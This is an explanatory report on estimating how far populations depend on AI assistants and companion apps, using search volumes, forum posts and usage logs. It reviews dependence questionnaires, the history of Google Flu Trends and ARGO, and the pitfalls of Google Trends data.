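# Measuring population-level dependence on AI assistants from search, forum and usage data

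## What dependence on AI means and what traces it leaves

Dependence on an AI assistant means that a person would find it hard, distressing or damaging to do without the assistant. AI assistants include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer friendship or romance. Psychologists, lawmakers and the companies that run these systems want to know how common dependence is and whether it is spreading. Surveys give part of the answer, but they are slow and rely on people being able and willing to describe their own habits. People also leave traces, which are records produced as a by-product of their behaviour, such as search queries, forum posts and entries in a company's usage logs. This report examines whether these traces can show how far a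 population depends on AI assistants.

Dependence is hard to measure from traces because it concerns what would happen if the assistant went away, and a trace only records something a person did.

### Three forms of dependence

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI assistant for comfort, company or attachment that the person would miss if it stopped. An example is someone who tells a chatbot about their day every evening and feels lonely when the app is down. Decision delegation means asking the assistant to make a judgment or choice that the person would otherwise have made, even one as small as where to eat. Daily-life substitution means using the assistant in place of another activity, source or person, as when someone asks ChatGPT about a rash instead of searching the web.

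A single conversation can involve several forms of reliance. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may be seeking comfort, handing over a decision and replacing a phone call to a sister. These forms still need to be distinguished because they appear in different records and relate to dependence differently. Substitution is probably the easiest to observe, since the displaced activity declines and may already be tracked. It is also the weakest sign of dependence, because a person who has given up web searches can usually go back to them easily.

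Researchers have not agreed on terms for dependence on AI. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, often with a questionnaire that measured something other than the concept they had named. They sorted the studies into compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance and emotional dependence. Cognitive over-reliance is close to decision delegation but also covers learning and schoolwork. Substitution has no separate category. Almost all the studies were surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time. Of the 37 studies, 20 drew on college or university students, so the questionnaire evidence that could be used to test a trace comes largely from students.

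### Why use is not dependence

Most traces measure how much people use AI, but heavy use doesn't by itself show dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in managing distress. Psychologists look for other markers, many of them borrowed from research on addiction. The usual ones are distress when access ends, failed attempts to stop, neglect of other people or duties, and losing the ability to manage without AI.

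Loss of ability is easiest to see when people have to work without the assistant. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues had ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, go four working days without ChatGPT or any other large language model. Some participants put tasks off until the study was over. One undergraduate, who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, would have declined to take part if one had fallen in those days. A usage log from the week before could not have distinguished that student from a classmate who opened ChatGPT just as often but could code well alone. The researchers chose people who already used these systems heavily and scored as dependent, so the study illustrates dependence but can't show how common it is.

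The number of people who count as dependent also varies with the definition. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reserves the word for cases with impaired control or functional harm. That definition is stricter than "hard, distressing or costly to do without" and could exclude a contented user who would struggle without the assistant.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emotional reliance on AI from both overreliance and harm. It defines overreliance as relying on an AI for comfort in a way that is compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. In 114 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, behaviour relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2 per cent and observable harm to the person or their relationships in 10.5 per cent, so using the first figure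 as a rate of harm would overstate harm about sixfold.

### How questionnaires measure it

The standard way to measure dependence is to ask people how far they agree with a series of statements. Two from the AI Dependence Scale are "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". The second corresponds to one marker of dependence, distress when access ends. Both derive from addiction questionnaires, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that items about craving and withdrawal may confound emotional with functional dependence. For example, a programmer with a deadline and a widower who talks to the chatbot every evening can both agree that they feel uneasy without it.

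Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) designed the LLM-D12 partly in response to this reliance on addiction symptoms. Its twelve items form two subscales. One measures instrumental dependency, or relying on the system for tasks, and the other measures relationship dependency, or treating it as something like a social partner. Oh and colleagues used only the instrumental items, which give scores from 6 to 36, and their ten participants scored between 16 and 30. They also mention a separate LLM Dependence Scale as another recent attempt to measure dependence. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) explains that the LLM-D12 does not diagnose addiction, since it does not require relapse or total loss of control.

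Scores on the relational subscale are not fully comparable across languages. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) found that the strength of some relational items varied between languages, even though the two-part structure held up. A gap between two countries' scores could therefore partly reflect differences in how people talk about closeness. The study also found that more frequent users tended to score higher on both subscales, which gives some support for using activity as a proxy for dependence.

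Substitution gets less attention. The closest thing to a measure of it is part of the AI Attachment Scale, a 15-item questionnaire that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. According to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, the scale separates emotional closeness from "social substitution", meaning AI interaction in place of human contact. It doesn't cover AI replacing things like search engines and recipe books.

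### When people call themselves dependent

More fundamentally, the questionnaires may miss what people mean by "dependence". *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots mostly disagreed with the items on existing dependence scales. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a four-point scale, compared with 1 for everyone else. Both groups' median answer to a statement about being unable to bear losing access was the lowest possible.

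Participants described dependence as a combination of chronic chatbot use, a drive for efficiency, and delegation of learning, decisions and emotional work. One felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Another knew someone who had asked a chatbot to set their children's daily routine, including bedtimes. Only five of the participants who described themselves as dependent used chatbots for companionship.

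Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales need rethinking. They may be right, but the mismatch could also arise because young people use "dependent" loosely, for something they do all the time and feel slightly guilty about. The wording of the items matters too, since someone can accept being dependent and still deny relying on a chatbot "too much". The sample was recruited through an intern newsletter and a paid research panel, so we cannot tell from it how common any of this is among young adults in general.

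People who described themselves as dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Frequency of use had a correlation of 0.53 with self-rated dependence, but the length of a single session did not distinguish the groups. If this holds elsewhere, analysts with access to logs should give more weight to how often people return than to how long they stay. Even so, a correlation of 0.53 means that many frequent users do not feel dependent.

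### How strong is the evidence for attachment?

Some psychologists doubt that the stronger labels fit at all. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound construct. In a critical narrative review of emotional bonds in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots and found that they do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

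The test was demanding because, in classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers on separation. Liking a chatbot and talking to it daily satisfies none of these conditions by itself. The review establishes that a forum post in which someone says they are "addicted" or "attached" cannot count as a case in the psychologist's sense without more evidence. It does not show that attachment to AI is rare, because it covered only twelve studies, the set was not exhaustive, and the team had to reconstruct it after the original search logs were lost.

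*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional dependence extends beyond the small group who seek out companion apps, because emotional support from AI usually begins by accident, in the middle of a task. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague, gets a warm reply, and is readier to bring a personal problem next time. The paper's main evidence is a study in collaboration with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3 per cent and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Among those who had open-ended conversations, the preference for a human fell by 5.4 per cent and the preference for an AI rose by 9.5 per cent.

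People assigned non-personal topics hardly changed, which suggests that routine task use is not enough unless the conversation turns personal. The outcome was also a stated preference, which falls some way short of dependence. But if the accidental route is common, data on companion-app searches and downloads will miss many of the people who matter. Surveys may miss them too. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research in which 92.9 per cent of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, while 11.8 per cent acknowledged using AI for companionship. These percentages alone don't establish whether the students were unaware of what they were doing or the researchers' definition of companionship included a lot of ordinary friendliness.

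### Where the evidence comes from

Four kinds of trace are in common use. Surveys and donated chat histories serve mainly as checks on them.

| Source | What it records | Who holds it | Forms of dependence it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search volumes | How often people search for a term | Search companies, chiefly Google | Substitution, if searches on other subjects fall; hints of emotional reliance |
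| Forum posts | What people choose to write about their own or others' use | Platforms such as Reddit | Emotional reliance and decision delegation, among those who post |
| Company logs | Messages and times of use within one product | AI companies | Emotional reliance and decision delegation, from the content of chats |
| Browsing panels | Sites and apps that panel members open | Market-research firms and academic teams | Substitution |
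| Surveys | Answers about habits and feelings | Polling organisations and universities | All three, as far as people notice and admit them |
| Donated chat histories | Conversations that users download and hand over | Research teams | Emotional reliance and decision delegation, for individuals over time |

Every trace in the table is a proxy, something researchers measure in place of what they want to know. To test a proxy, they compare it with a benchmark measure, an independent measurement they accept as close enough to the truth. Researchers could check Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from searches, against official figures on visits to doctors. There are no official figures for dependence on AI, so the best available benchmarks are the questionnaires, with the weaknesses described above.

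The other persistent problem is selection bias, which arises when the people observed differ from the population in the quantity being measured. Suppose that 5 in 100 users of an assistant are dependent, and that dependent users are four times as likely as others to post about the assistant on a forum. Then about 17 per cent of the people posting will be dependent, more than three times the share among all users.

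### Level, trend and early warning

How much this matters depends on what the measure is for. The forum in the example can't give the level, meaning the share of a population that is dependent now, unless someone knows the factor of four and can correct for it.

The trend is whether the share is rising or falling, and a biased source can get this right as long as its bias stays constant. If true dependence doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, the share among posters would rise from 17 to about 31 per cent, which overstates the level but shows the correct direction. But the bias can change. If dependence stayed at 5 per cent while a new support group on the forum made dependent users eight times as likely to post as other users, their share among posters would reach about 30 per cent. From the posts alone, an observer could hardly tell this from a real doubling.

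A measure used for early warning has to change before slower evidence, such as an annual survey, does, and it must not give too many false alarms. It does not need to measure the size of the change accurately. Search and forum data are natural candidates because they arrive within days, but they also respond to publicity. A newspaper series on chatbot addiction could increase searches for the phrase without any more people becoming dependent.

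## Google Flu Trends and the record of search-based estimates

In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a public service that estimated current flu activity in the United States from Google searches. Its estimates were nowcasts, meaning estimates of the present value of a quantity whose official figure arrives later. The official figure came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects reports from a network of doctors and publishes the percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness. The CDC's reports ran one to two weeks behind events, while Google's estimates took about a day. Google ran the service until 2015. Because the CDC published its figure every week, outsiders could measure the service's errors week by week, and several teams did.

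### How Google Flu Trends worked

The method comes from Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They first counted how often people in the United States typed each of 50 million common queries each week from 2003 to 2008. A query meant an exact string of words, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" counted separately. They then divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place that week, so that growth in the use of Google would not look like an epidemic.

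Next they tested each query separately. For each of nine US regions, a program fitted a simple model that predicted the CDC percentage from that one query's share. It fitted the model on three-quarters of the 128 weeks, compared the model's estimates with the CDC figures for the remaining quarter, and repeated this until each quarter had served as the test. With 50 million queries and nine regions, this produced 450 million models. The researchers gave the program no list of flu words, so a query ranked highly only if its rises and falls matched those in the CDC data across the regions.

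The researchers then kept the top 45 queries, which gave the best fit. All 45 had some connection to flu, such as its symptoms, remedies or complications. The top 100 also included unrelated searches, such as those about high school basketball, and adding query 81, "oscar nominations", made accuracy drop steeply. These searches matched the flu data because Americans search for both topics during flu season.

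Finally, they added up the shares of the 45 queries to get a single number, Q, and related it to P, the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

The logit of a proportion is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), and using it keeps every estimate between 0 and 100 per cent. The researchers estimated the constants β₀ and β₁ from 1,152 data points, one for each of the 128 weeks in each region, and ε is the error. To get an estimate for a new week, Google only had to compute Q and solve the formula for P. Over 42 later weeks not used to build the model, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures, where 1 is a perfect match.

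Ginsberg and colleagues presented Google Flu Trends as a prompt for further investigation. They warned that a drug recall, or panic among healthy people during a pandemic, could increase flu searches and cause a false alarm.

### Two failures in opposite directions

In spring 2009, Google Flu Trends missed the spread of a new flu strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", through the United States. This was its first big failure, and the reverse of the one its developers had feared. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten flu seasons of estimates with public health data. For the first pandemic wave, Google's estimates of illness above the normal seasonal level were 30 to 40 times too low. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3 per cent of emergency department visits, while the Google estimate for the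 state peaked at 1.4 per cent.

People had changed what they searched for. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and the CDC, found that people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than they usually did at the same level of flu. Queries about such complications had made up 48 per cent of the model's search volume. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures well, but they were a small share of the total. The model left out "swine flu", a popular search, because it included only queries that had matched flu in earlier seasons. The official figure may also have shifted slightly, since people with mild symptoms were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic.

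Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries, most of them directly about flu. This version followed the national autumn wave closely but later began to overestimate flu. It did so in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, according to Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. The worst errors came in the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimate peaked at 10.6 per cent of doctor visits and the official figure at 6.1 per cent, according to Olson and colleagues. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues recount in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) that by early 2013 the journal *Nature* was reporting that the estimate was more than double the CDC figure. The gap in a single week could exceed the gap between the two peaks because Google's peak came three weeks after the official one.

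Olson and colleagues report a squared correlation of 0.90 between Google's estimates and the official ones for the 2012–13 season, even though Google's estimate of the season's total excess illness was 2.7 times the official one. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. Katsikopoulos and colleagues give the example of predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. A high correlation is therefore some evidence that a trace follows a trend, but almost no evidence that it gives the correct level.

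The correlation can also depend heavily on which weeks are included. For the first pandemic wave, Cook and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.29 between the original model and the national CDC figures. Olson and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95, for the same model and almost the same period. The dates differed slightly, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense media attention, which probably explains much of the discrepancy.

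Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014. Lazer and colleagues note that the redesign after the 2012–13 season included a way of damping unusual spikes caused by the media. Google closed the service in 2015.

### Why the estimates went wrong

The same researchers found that one cause was overfitting, which happens when a model matches accidental features of the data used to build it and so performs worse on new data. Google had 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to match. If each irrelevant query had a one in 100,000 chance of fitting the flu figures well by accident, about 500 out of 50 million would fit. The real danger was greater, because all the flu in the original data was winter flu, and anything that peaks each winter will resemble it. A model that relies partly on the season will miss an outbreak in May.

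However, Castle (2021) points out in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* that a strict enough selection rule can prevent overfitting by keeping out irrelevant variables, however many candidates there are. In her example, a researcher who tests 10,000 irrelevant variables at a threshold of one in 10,000 will keep about one of them. The same threshold would let through about 5,000 of 50 million queries, so Google would have needed a far stricter one.

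A second cause was instrument change, meaning that the tool producing the data changed during the study. Google adjusts its search engine constantly, and its blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In June 2011 the company reported that it had started suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who looked up flu might now click through to a search about flu treatments, adding to the count without anyone else being ill. Searches about treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors in Google Flu Trends. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Google never published the queries in its model.

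News coverage is the more popular explanation for the overestimates, and it probably made them worse in the 2012–13 season. But it can't explain the whole run of them, which began in August 2011 and continued for two years. The 2009 pandemic also received enormous coverage, and the original model underestimated it.

The remaining cause was that Google didn't recalibrate the model as new official figures came in. The CDC's weekly figures would have exposed the drift, and an estimate that was too high one week was likely to be too high the next, so anyone could have used last month's error to correct this month's estimate. Google Flu Trends was meant to save one or two weeks, but even a projection from CDC figures that were already three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu.

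### Combining searches with official figures

The searches were still useful, since researchers who combined them with recent official data usually did better than with either source alone. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* compares two models that were alike except that one also used Google Flu Trends. When the researchers constantly updated both models, adding the search data cut the average error by between 16.0 and 52.7 per cent, depending on how many past weeks they trained on. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected Google's estimates using Google's and the official figures from the previous three weeks. Errors fell by 44 per cent overall and by 80 per cent in 2012–13, so most of that season's overestimate was avoidable.

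The best-known repair is ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data", which Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) introduced in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Autoregression means predicting a series from its own past. In outline, the ARGO equation is:

y(t) = μ + [α₁y(t−1) + … + α₅₂y(t−52)] + [β₁X₁(t) + … + β₁₀₀X₁₀₀(t)] + ε

Here y(t) is the logit of the CDC percentage in week t. The first bracket contains the official figures for the previous 52 weeks, which reflect both recent flu activity and the time of year. The second contains the current volumes of 100 search queries, on a logarithmic scale. Each α and β is a weight. Google combined its queries into one total, but ARGO gives each query its own weight, so a query that stops tracking flu can drop out without making the others less useful.

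ARGO re-estimates all its weights every week from the latest two years of data. Ordinary regression can't estimate 152 weights from 104 weeks of data, so the method adds a penalty that grows with the size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. On average, only 14 of the 100 queries had a nonzero weight in a given week. The early candidates included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", which ARGO often gave a weight of zero.

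Yang and colleagues tested the method on data from March 2009 to July 2015, using only information available before each estimate. They measured each method's typical error as a root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, and divided it by the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 season | 2013–14 season |
|---|---|---|---|
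| Repeat last week's CDC figure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 | 0.99 |
| Regression on the last three CDC figures | 0.96 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| Google Flu Trends plus the last three CDC figures | 0.91 | 1.28 | 0.99 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Simply adding Google's estimate to recent official figures improved accuracy only slightly over the whole period and reduced it in 2012–13. Most of the improvement came with ARGO. It is harder to say how much of that improvement is due to the search data, because ARGO also uses a full year of past flu figures, while the simpler regression uses three weeks.

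Weekly re-estimation helps ARGO adjust to unexpected changes. In the first week of the 2009 pandemic, its estimate was too low because the figures for past springs pulled it down. The next week, ARGO gave less weight to past flu figures and more to current searches, and the estimate recovered. When searches surged in 2012–13, ARGO missed the peak by one week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applies ARGO to eight Latin American countries, explains that past flu figures also reduce the effect of search spikes that news reports may have caused.

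Versions of ARGO for smaller areas have done well too. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019), in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, report errors across US regions 30 per cent lower than those of the best alternative they tested. But these models still depend on Google's search engine. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden change in how it works or displays health information would reduce ARGO's accuracy until the model's weights adjusted.

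### A rule with one number in it

Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that Google Flu Trends was less accurate than the simplest rule available, which assumes that this week's percentage of flu-related visits equals last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The CDC revises its figures after publishing them, which might have made the rule look more accurate than it was, so the researchers repeated the test with the figures as first released. The rule was still more accurate, with an average error of 0.27 percentage points compared with 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

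They argue that simple rules often outdo complicated models when conditions change quickly. Castle accepts the result but disputes the reason. She thinks the rule succeeds because it adapts. If flu suddenly shifts to a new level, the rule is wrong for one week and then right again, whereas a fixed model can stay wrong indefinitely. A complicated model that adapts can do as well or better. The rule fails badly while an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, its estimate will always be half the true figure.

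Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that the comparison covers only one series, which is weak support for a general claim about simple rules. They also note that combining several flu forecasts has tended to beat the individual ones. Both replies nevertheless endorse testing complex models against simple alternatives. ARGO passes that test, with a typical error 39 per cent below that of repeating last week's figure. Google Flu Trends failed it despite a correlation of 0.97, so a high correlation alone does not show that a model beats a simple alternative.

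### Searches and inner states

Attempts to track mental distress from searches are a closer comparison to measuring dependence on AI assistants than flu tracking is, because dependence is partly a matter of feeling, while flu has physical symptoms that people look up when they fall ill. In *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates*, Tran, Andel and colleagues (2017) examined whether search volumes from Google Trends could predict suicide rates in the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Google Trends is a public tool that reports the relative popularity of a search term on a scale from 0 to 100.

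Earlier studies had found strong associations between searches and suicide rates, including a correlation of 0.70 in one American study. Many had compared the raw series, and two series that share a trend or a yearly cycle will correlate even if they are unrelated. Tran and colleagues therefore modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in each search series, used that model to filter both the searches and the suicide rates, and checked whether the remainders were correlated. They allowed for a lag of up to three months in either direction and looked separately at age groups and, among older people, at men and women.

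They calculated 1,043 correlations, of which about 87 (8.34 per cent) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 52 (5 per cent). The significant results made little sense, although the excess might suggest a faint signal. Searches for "depression", for example, tended to precede lower suicide rates, and American searches for "suicide prevention" preceded higher rates among older men. The two largest correlations were for the same search term and the same group of people, one month apart, but had opposite signs.

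The data were less reliable for the smaller countries. When the researchers requested the same series on ten consecutive days, Google Trends returned slightly different numbers each time. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the American series for "suicide" scored 0.99 and the Austrian series for "depression" only 0.63.

Tran and colleagues think the approach assumes that most people who search for suicide-related terms are having suicidal thoughts, and that such searches are closely tied to what people go on to do. They think both assumptions are probably false. They cite a study in which 22.5 per cent of young adults in the United Kingdom had looked for content about suicide or self-harm online, far more than could be at immediate risk. Other evidence suggests that many people who search for suicide-related terms end up on entertainment pages.

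Some of the series were short and the analysis was monthly, so it could have missed a weak relationship. Testing a measure of AI dependence will be harder in one respect, because nobody counts dependent users the way governments count suicides. A search-based measure of AI dependence would also rest on the same two assumptions. A search for "ChatGPT addiction" may come from a worried parent, a student writing an essay or a journalist, and many people who would struggle without ChatGPT may never search for the phrase.

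### When search-based estimates have worked

The flu researchers got useful results when they had a frequent benchmark. Weekly CDC figures let them spot an error within a week or two and correct it. Olson and colleagues observe that Google set up its service in places that already had good flu surveillance, so the searches added speed to a system that worked without them. Search data is most needed where official figures are missing, but nobody can check its accuracy there.

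They also needed the search engine and people's vocabulary to stay reasonably stable. Small changes in either did limited harm as long as the model could adjust, but a large change between two benchmark readings looks exactly like a change in the thing being measured.

Recalibration dealt with slower drift, but it requires frequent benchmark data. ARGO's two-year window contains 104 weekly official readings, while an annual survey would supply only two in the same period.

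The last condition was a simple baseline for comparison. For flu this was the previous week's official figure, and for AI dependence it would be the latest survey result, carried forward unchanged. A search index that is no more accurate than this baseline has no value as a nowcast, even if it seems to have closely matched past official figures or survey results.

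## Search volumes as a measure of dependence on AI

Google publishes data on search volumes through Google Trends, the free tool that Tran and colleagues used to study suicide-related searches. It covers most countries, goes back to 2004 and shows new searches within minutes, but it doesn't show how many searches people made. Google handles more than 90 per cent of searches worldwide, so anyone who wants to track dependence on AI from searches will probably start with Google Trends.

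### How Google Trends makes a number

A Google Trends value is a share of searches on a scale from 0 to 100. In its guide to the data, Google explains that it takes a sample of all searches and divides the number that contain a given term by the total for the same place and time. It then scales the results so that the highest value in the period is 100. If the sample for week t contains n(t) searches, and k(t) of them include the term, then:

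index(t) = 100 × [k(t) / n(t)] / M

Here M is the largest value of k/n in any week of the period.

Because the index measures a term's share of all searches, it can fall while searches for the term rise. Suppose people in one region make 1 million searches in January and 1,000 of them include "ai girlfriend", a share of 0.1 per cent. In July they make 1.5 million searches, and 1,200 include the phrase, a share of 0.08 per cent. If January's share is the peak, the index drops from 100 to 80 even though searches for the phrase rose by a fifth.

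The opposite error is a particular risk with AI. If people start taking everyday questions to a chatbot, the total number of Google searches could fall, and the index would rise for any term whose searches held steady. A term with a steady 1,000 searches would rise 25 per cent on the index if the total fell from 1 million to 800,000.

The scale also depends on the dates a researcher picks. If those dates include an enormous spike, its peak becomes 100 and every other week's score falls. Moon and Barlev (2026) warn in their tutorial, *Google-Search Data for Psychological Scientists*, that because Google rounds scores to whole numbers, a big enough spike can erase all the variation in the remaining data.

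Google Trends removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time. This makes sense for measuring how widespread an interest is, but it discards some of the behaviour that compulsive use would produce. Trends also shows a zero when too few people searched for a term, and Google adds a little random noise to protect privacy. Google warns that Trends is not a scientific poll.

### Why two downloads disagree

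The numbers that Tran and colleagues downloaded varied from day to day because Google draws a new sample each day. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, repeatedly downloaded the 2009–2019 series for "GDP Growth". Two downloads for Brazil had a correlation of only 0.496, and the lowest correlation between downloads for the United States was 0.516. Very popular terms vary much less, so the national series for "chatgpt" is probably stable.

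The random error depends mainly on how many searches for the term are in the sample. With k searches, the typical error is about 1/√k of the true value, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 searches and 20 per cent for 25. Results for rare phrases and small regions are therefore noisy.

Moon and Barlev tested how closely repeated downloads of Google search data agree. On six days, they downloaded data for the phrase "I'm sad" and for the broader topic of sadness, in which Google groups related searches, for the whole United States and for each state. Agreement was better for the broad topic, for larger populations and for weekly rather than daily data. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, series without zeros averaged 0.95, those with up to 10 per cent zeros averaged 0.73, and those with more than 50 per cent zeros averaged 0.06. In a small state, data for a phrase as specific as "addicted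 to character ai" could easily be more than half zeros.

The usual remedy is to download the same series on several days and average the results. When Medeiros and Pires compared the average of seven downloads with the average of seven others, the correlation rose to 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States. This is close to what theory predicts. If single downloads have a correlation of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between averages of m downloads:

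m × r / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Single downloads for Brazil had an average correlation of 0.535 with each other, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.89 between averages of seven downloads. For a series whose downloads have a correlation of 0.06, reaching 0.90 would require averaging 141 downloads.

*Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) points out that Google returns identical numbers to anyone who repeats a request within 24 hours, so collecting that many different samples would take more than four months. In *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends*, Fang, Burger and colleagues (2020) partly got round this limit by requesting slightly different date ranges that all included the day they wanted, then putting the results on a common scale.

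Few researchers take any of these precautions. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* (Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, 2025) reviewed 360 studies published by the end of 2021 and found that only 7 per cent used more than one sample.

Averaging can't correct for changes in Google's methods. Google Trends charts carry a note that an "improvement to our data collection system" took effect on 1 January 2022, with no further details. Djorno and colleagues cite evidence that it raised reported volumes, and they warn against comparing data from before and after the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months later, so searches for "chatgpt" are unaffected. But to study whether people searched less for recipes or more for "loneliness" after ChatGPT appeared, researchers would need several years of earlier data, most of it from before the change.

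The data may have changed again in early 2024, when Djorno and colleagues saw the number of zeros in their flu search data rise by 40 per cent. Adding the raw search data to their model made its forecasts of flu hospital admissions worse. After they grouped related terms, smoothed out noise and removed long-term trends, the same data improved national forecasts by 58 per cent.

### What a search could mean

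Searches may reveal dependence that surveys miss, because people type things into Google that they might not tell an interviewer, and some may be embarrassed to admit that they rely on a chatbot for company. Moon and Barlev describe a study in which the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz found that parts of the United States with more searches for racist slurs voted less for Barack Obama in 2008 than earlier elections would predict. Polls had largely missed this. Moon and Barlev also cite researchers who checked searches about sadness, stress and other negative emotions against British polling, then used them to track well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic. The poor results for suicide therefore don't mean that searches can't measure other inner states.

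Searches for a phrase can track an attitude even if some of the people who type it don't share that attitude. Hölzl and colleagues note that searches for "God" closely track how religious an area is, even though many come from people looking for the video game *God of War*. This works when the irrelevant searches are spread fairly evenly. With AI, the irrelevant searches probably change more than the relevant ones, because product launches, outages, lawsuits and news stories all prompt them.

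In *Mental Health Applications of Generative AI and Large Language Modeling*, Banerjee, Dunn and colleagues (2024) tracked American searches for "AI and mental health" during 2023 and forecast that interest would rise by 114 per cent during 2024. They attributed some of the peaks to news announcements. They interpreted the searches as a sign of public awareness and did not check them against a survey. The search data do not support the much stronger conclusion that more people were turning to AI for comfort.

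The obvious query to start with is "chatgpt", which has plenty of data. Many people who type it want to reach the website. Others are curious, have seen a news story or want to know about the company. By default, Google Trends also counts longer searches that contain the word, such as "chatgpt lawsuit".

The bigger problem is that the most frequent users are likely to stop searching. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day will probably install the app or bookmark the site, and Google's search data doesn't record visits made either way. Suppose that an assistant has 1 million users in its first year, and all of them reach it by searching for its name twice a week, making 2 million searches a week. A year later it has 3 million users, but four in five open the app directly. The other 600,000 still search twice a week, making 1.2 million searches, so weekly searches have fallen by 40 per cent even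 though the number of users has tripled.

The users who disappear from search data are also likely to be the most habitual ones, so the remaining searches come disproportionately from newcomers and occasional users. Browsing records from home computers similarly miss use that moves to the phone app, which is partly why *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) counts a household as having adopted ChatGPT after a single visit to the site.

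Searches for "chatgpt down" look more promising because they come from people who have just lost access. A regular user who doesn't normally search for ChatGPT may do so when the app stops working. But the search shows only that someone wanted to know whether the fault was at their end. A mildly annoyed user and a desperate one type the same words, and Google may count someone who checks ten times in an hour only once. The size of the spike also depends on how long the outage lasts, what time of day it starts and how many people use the service. If the number of users doubles between two similar outages and the spike doubles too, the average user is no more likely to search than before.

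People who search for "ai girlfriend" may be lonely, but they may also be curious about a news story, looking for pornography or writing an article. Those who do want a companion are probably still choosing one. Once they have chosen an app, they have little reason to search for the phrase again, so its search volume is a better measure of interest in starting than of attachment. This measure would also miss the accidental route that Shi and colleagues describe. Other searches for AI products also look like shopping. On Google's page about AI searches in the United States, the most popular searches beginning "best ai for" are for coding, writing and math.

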